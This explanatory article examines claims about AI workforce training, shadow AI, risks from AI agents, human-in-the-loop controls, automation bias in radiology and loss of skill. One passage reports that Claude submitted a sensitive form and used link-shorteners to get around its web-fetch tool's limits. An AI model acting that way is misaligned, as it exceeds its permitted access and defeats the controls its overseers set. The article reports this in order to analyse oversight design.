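The organisation then developed a four-hour in-person workshop and made it compulsory for all staff. The organisers feared that people would say they were too busy, but Eitel-Porter said demand for the first courses overwhelmed the organisers. Staff's "level of confidence and trust in AI" rose from around 20 to 30% before the training to over 90% afterwards. He admitted that he sees few, if any, large companies giving every employee four hours of in-person training.

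Eitel-Porter's magazine article instead gives the same percentages for employees' "self-reported understanding". Trusting AI, feeling confident about using it and believing that one understands it are three different things. A sceptical investigator might leave the workshop understanding AI much better and trusting it less. The Ombudsman had planned to measure "trust and confidence" in using AI at work, which is closer to what Eitel-Porter said on the podcast, but its strategy was written before the results. Without the survey's wording and the number of respondents, nobody can tell exactly what rose to 90%.

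The workshop probably did change something. If staff answered shortly before and shortly after it, outside events are unlikely to explain such a large jump. But people who have just spent half a day on a compulsory course know which answer their employer hopes for, and enthusiasm often fades. The Ombudsman ran the workshop several times, so it could easily have addressed some of these doubts. Staff waiting for a later session could have taken the same survey twice as a comparison group, and everyone could have answered it again after six months.

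Even a lasting rise in confidence would not show that people had become more competent. The Ombudsman uses a similar measure for its complaint-handling courses for councils and care providers, whose participants reported feeling 24% more confident on average in 2024–25. To test competence in AI, the Ombudsman could give investigators a file sorted by software, with a few documents deliberately out of order or credited to the wrong person, and count the mistakes they found. Such a test matters because more trust is an improvement only if people have good reason for it, as Eitel-Porter's definition requires, and people can trust even an accurate system too much.

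The four-hour workshop for 300 people would take 1,200 working hours. The Ombudsman completed 4,441 investigations in 2024–25, so saving only about 16 minutes on each would recover those hours within a year, not counting the cost of trainers and software. The saving would have to come from staff using AI tools better than they would have without the course.

The Ombudsman has set itself a test of this kind. Its strategy says it intends to show in pilots that the tools measurably cut the time some investigative tasks take before it uses them everywhere. In January 2026, the Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* announced a chatbot that answers the public's questions about making a complaint. The organisation said only that it had "been looking at" ways to use AI for administrative tasks within investigations. It plans to have successful uses in full operation by the end of March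 2027. The case is good evidence that staff welcomed serious training, but until the Ombudsman publishes timings, it is only weak evidence of a return on that training.

### Can training stop shadow AI?

Eitel-Porter also relies on training to deal with shadow AI. Blackwell's figure for this, up to 90% of employees, was a misremembered finding from MIT NANDA. Lichtenberg reported that employees at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools and that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. A company could count towards the 90% even if only a small minority of its staff used personal tools. Blackwell's comparison of executives' and employees' belief in AI came from unnamed "surveys" and is best left out of the argument.

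Eitel-Porter said companies should put technical guardrails in place, but that these alone cannot control chatbots because chatbots are everywhere. He compared the problem to phishing emails, which trick people into clicking on a harmful link. Filters stop many of them, but some get through, so companies send staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks sees a warning and, after a second mistake, may have to take another course. He wants AI training to be just as engaging, so that people take personal responsibility for how they use AI.

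The comparison works well for teaching people to stop and think before acting, but less well for enforcement. A company knows who clicked on its fake email, but it may never learn that a manager pasted forty CVs into a chatbot on her own phone. The motives also differ, since nobody wants to fall for a phishing email, whereas employees choose personal chatbots because they find them useful. According to MIT NANDA, these tools often brought a better return than companies' formal projects.

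Training can teach the manager why applicants' details do not belong in a personal account. But if her employer is among the majority that had bought no official subscription, she has to either break the rule or read all forty CVs herself. An approved tool that worked as well as her own chatbot would remove much of the temptation, and the company could see how she used it.

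## Can people keep AI agents in check?

Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that AI agents are riskier than the other two kinds of AI he distinguishes because they can act. A manager who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot still has to decide what to do with the answer, but an agent could go on to email rejections to thirty-five of the applicants.

Eitel-Porter compared traditional AI, which makes predictions, to a far more sophisticated form of regression analysis, the standard statistical method for estimating how one quantity depends on others. Generative AI creates content, but the content stays on the screen until somebody uses it. He said this keeps a human in the loop "by default", meaning that a person has to approve the output, or can stop it, before anything happens. With an agent, he said, there is "no automatic human breakwater". In his dinner-party example, the host could even give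 the agent a credit card.

This ranking is a good rule of thumb, but whether a person can step in also depends on how a company sets up its system. The invented retailer could let its ranking software, which is traditional AI, reject the bottom half of applicants without a recruiter seeing their applications. An agent that needed a person's approval before every purchase would be safer. But agents can fail in more ways. Ranking software can only rank people badly, while an agent with access to email, customer records and a company card can fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

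According to the Audible episode notes, Eitel-Porter does not dismiss the possibility that an agent could badly damage a mid-sized business by deleting records, spending its cash or exposing its data before anyone noticed. Such companies may adopt powerful tools faster than they build controls.

### Are agents really so capable?

His joint appearance with Dongha on The Business of AI gives a calmer picture. According to the episode's notes, today's agents do "mostly advanced search and orchestration, not deep planning", and companies need not fear missing out on them. Orchestration here means passing a task between tools in the right order. The notes do not attribute this view to either man, but Dongha is the likelier source because he researched agents in the 1990s and the notes contrast today's products with what "agent" meant then.

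Eitel-Porter said on Arkaro Insights that some companies say they use agents but really use robotic process automation, software that follows fixed steps and has existed for years. He said real agents are much more open in what they can understand and do. In December 2025 he thought only a few companies were starting to use them.

By October 2026, "search and orchestration" understated what AI agents could do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Working around an obstacle takes more than search, but individual cases cannot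 show how often agents do this or how well they plan over longer periods.

An agent can do harm without planning deeply. One that only searches a supplier's website and passes the result to a payment tool can buy the wrong thing. Dongha's probable view of how clever agents are is therefore compatible with Eitel-Porter's concern about what companies allow them to do.

### What rules can a company set?

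Eitel-Porter told Arkaro Insights that in the short and medium term the only way to control agents is to have "a lot of human in the loop controls". A company might let an agent spend up to £10 without approval, or require a person to approve every transaction. It can also limit the agent to tools the company has checked and data sources it trusts. He illustrated trusted sources with the example of a cook who accepts recipes only from one particular chef. His co-author Vogel (2026) similarly argued in *EqualAI CEO*, an article for Fortune, that agents need permission rules before they act.

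Each rule has gaps. An agent with a £10 limit could place a hundred orders at £9 each, so the company also needs a daily total. A spending limit doesn't protect customer records, because an agent can delete them without spending anything. A list of permitted tools can also fail, because an agent may use a permitted tool in a way nobody intended. In some of the cases Anthropic described, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

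Rules are more reliable when something other than the agent enforces them. A payment card with a £10 limit will decline an £11 charge whether or not the agent has understood its instructions. Anthropic responded to the incidents by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), a much blunter measure than asking somebody to watch.

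Requiring an employee to approve every purchase has a different weakness, because she would probably stop reading long before the end of the list. If the retailer's agent made 500 purchases a day and she spent ten seconds on each, she would need nearly an hour and a half. If she reviewed only the 20 largest, she could spend about four minutes on each in the same time.

### Four agents book a holiday

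Companies often split a job between several agents. Eitel-Porter's example, which also appears in the book, is an employee who asks for five days off in the first week of August. One agent looks up the company's holiday policy, a second checks how many days she has left, and a third checks whether too many colleagues will be away. If the request passes these checks, a fourth books the leave.

He said each agent is typically more accurate because it has one small task, but he agreed with Blackwell that errors multiply along the way. If each of the four agents independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If each makes a mistake 1% of the time, the chance is about 3.9%. Splitting the job can still be worthwhile, because a single agent that did everything might make mistakes in more than 18.5% of requests.

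Real errors are rarely independent. The share of requests that go wrong could range from 5%, if the four agents always failed on the same requests, to 20%, if no two ever failed on the same one. Independent errors are close to the worst case, at least by this measure. But agents that fail together cannot expose one another's mistakes. If all of them took "the first week of August" to mean the week beginning on the 10th, the checks on policy, allowance and colleagues would all cover the wrong week, with no disagreement between them to reveal the mistake.

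The company could add a fifth agent to check the others. If it caught 80% of the faulty requests, the error rate would drop from 18.5% to 3.7%. It would catch far fewer if it ran on the same AI model and misread the date in the same way. The employee may be a better check, since she knows which week she wanted and can easily spot the mistake in the confirmation. A mistaken payment or a deleted database is harder to reverse, so a person has to check those actions before the agent takes them.

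### Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Such a check works only if the person is paying attention, and Eitel-Porter said he worries "a lot" about automation bias. On Arkaro Insights, he described an experiment in which researchers gave radiologists AI interpretations of images, some of them deliberately wrong. He said that "over time" accuracy fell from 80% to nearer 20% among less experienced radiologists and to about 45% among experienced ones.

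He did not name the study, but his figures match those in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published in the journal Radiology in May 2023. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

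| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Eitel-Porter remembered the numbers well but misstated what they compared. The study reported 80% and 20% accuracy depending on whether the software's suggestion was correct, not a decline over the session. A chart published with *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, shows that the time readers spent on each mammogram fell as the session went on. They may have become complacent, or they may just have got used to the software.

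The mistake matters because a fall over time would suggest that trust gradually makes people perform worse, whereas the experiment shows that wrong advice misleads them. The experiment also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may reflect how much the good advice helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) added that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

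Sánchez also described a smaller experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with its help. Because it included unaided reading, this experiment is better evidence that AI can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen, though the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

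Experience may protect people against AI errors more than Eitel-Porter's example suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly flagged something, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings in each group, the result does not overturn the mammography study, but it is a reason not to assume that experts always defer to the AI.

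Radiologists can still do better overall with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Automation bias may well have caused some misses in the AI group, but the extra cancers found outweighed them.

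The trial tested a whole workflow, in which the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two. Eitel-Porter would probably welcome the result, since he told Blackwell he "completely" agreed that people and machines can do better together in a well-designed workflow. Ideally, he said, the software would alert a doctor that a rare pattern had turned out to be cancer ten times before, and the doctor would look carefully.

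Agents may not fit that arrangement as well. Sánchez described another trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, yet GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on a scan, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a similar result from five studies with 731 people, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Approving a holiday takes little checking, but approving an agent's plan to reorganise a customer database is much more like checking a diagnosis.

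### Does better AI make the danger greater?

People can miss an AI's mistakes, and Eitel-Porter called it a "really worrying irony" that "the more accurate the AI becomes, the greater this risk becomes". People stay on their guard against a system that often fails, but a mistake that turns up 5% of the time is harder to spot. The notes to the Audible episode include the question of who stays alert for the 1% of cases that the AI gets wrong.

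His claim is plausible for any single error, but the total number of errors can still fall. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Errors made | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, 1,000 outputs | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better AI, 1,000 outputs | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Better AI, 5,000 outputs | 50 | 20% | 40 |

In the second row, the reviewers are four times worse at catching errors, yet fewer errors get through. Even if they caught none, ten of the better AI's errors would get through, the same number as with the weaker AI.

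The remaining errors could cost more, however, because better AI presumably eliminates the obvious mistakes first and leaves the ones that look right. If the ten errors left by the weaker system cost £100 each and the eight left by the better one cost £200 each, the total rises from £1,000 to £1,600. Harm could also grow because a company that trusts its AI more will probably use it more. In the third row, five times the work at the same catch rate leaves 40 errors. Eitel-Porter's warning is strongest for agents, because companies are likely to respond to greater accuracy by giving them more work and having them consult fewer people.

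All the readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study faced the same error rate, so the study did not test whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. A company could test this by giving some reviewers a batch with 50 planted errors and others a batch with 10.

### Speed bumps

Eitel-Porter suggested a remedy close to planted errors, something like the fake phishing emails companies send their staff, "to really keep people on their toes". Suppose the retailer added 40 harmless fake errors to the ten real ones in its 1,000 outputs. If regular practice brought the reviewers back to catching 80% of errors, only two real ones would get through, and the company would know the reviewers' catch rate. It would have to make sure that the agent never acted on the fakes.

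The notes to the Audible episode mention another remedy, "cognitive speed bumps", deliberate pauses that make people question a machine's output before they approve it. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One design made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another made them decide first, and the third showed the suggestion only if they asked for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People who already enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

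A more recent experiment comes closer to the work of supervising an agent. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review the steps an AI proposed for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted mistake. Asking people about the plan's assumptions led to the least over-reliance. The difference was statistically significant only when compared with asking what would happen if a step changed, not when compared with asking no question. People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not work best.

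*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of speed bump did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. A company should therefore test a pause on its own staff and task before relying on it. It should use pauses sparingly, because people can learn to click through a question that appears 500 times a day.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the designs that protected people best were the ones they trusted and liked least. This complicates Eitel-Porter's praise of the Ombudsman's training for raising staff's trust in AI. An organisation that judged its AI tools by how much staff trusted them would be tempted to remove the pauses that work. His two positions are consistent if training teaches people when to trust AI as well as how to use it, but knowing when to trust it is hard to teach. Sánchez described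 a trial of 44 doctors in which wrong advice from a language model made their reasoning less accurate, even though each had completed 20 hours of AI training, five times as long as the Ombudsman's course. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

### When people lose the skill

Pauses and planted errors are meant for reviewers who could spot a mistake but do not look hard enough. On IHRB's podcast, Eitel-Porter discussed the oversight paradox, in which reviewers do look but can no longer spot mistakes because they are out of practice. A recruiter who has not read a pile of CVs for five years may be a poor judge of how software ranks them, and someone new to the job may never have learned to assess CVs.

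The most direct evidence comes from a study, described by Sánchez, of four Polish endoscopy centres. Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres began using it routinely. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only three months on either side and was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. It also does not show that the loss was permanent.

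AI improves detection while doctors are using it. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share with at least one adenoma found from 40.4% to 54.8%. If its AI never failed, a hospital might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill, but it could not count on doctors who had lost that skill to notice when the AI went wrong. According to the notes to the Audible episode, a human in the loop is no "magic shield" and helps only if the person understands the system, stays alert and has the authority to intervene.

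The Ombudsman's rules deal with part of this problem, because investigators still read the files and decide the complaints, and so keep practising the skill that matters most. The retailer could similarly have recruiters rank one batch of applications in ten before they see the software's ranking. That would take time and reduce the savings from automation, but it would keep the recruiters in practice and show how often they and the software disagree.
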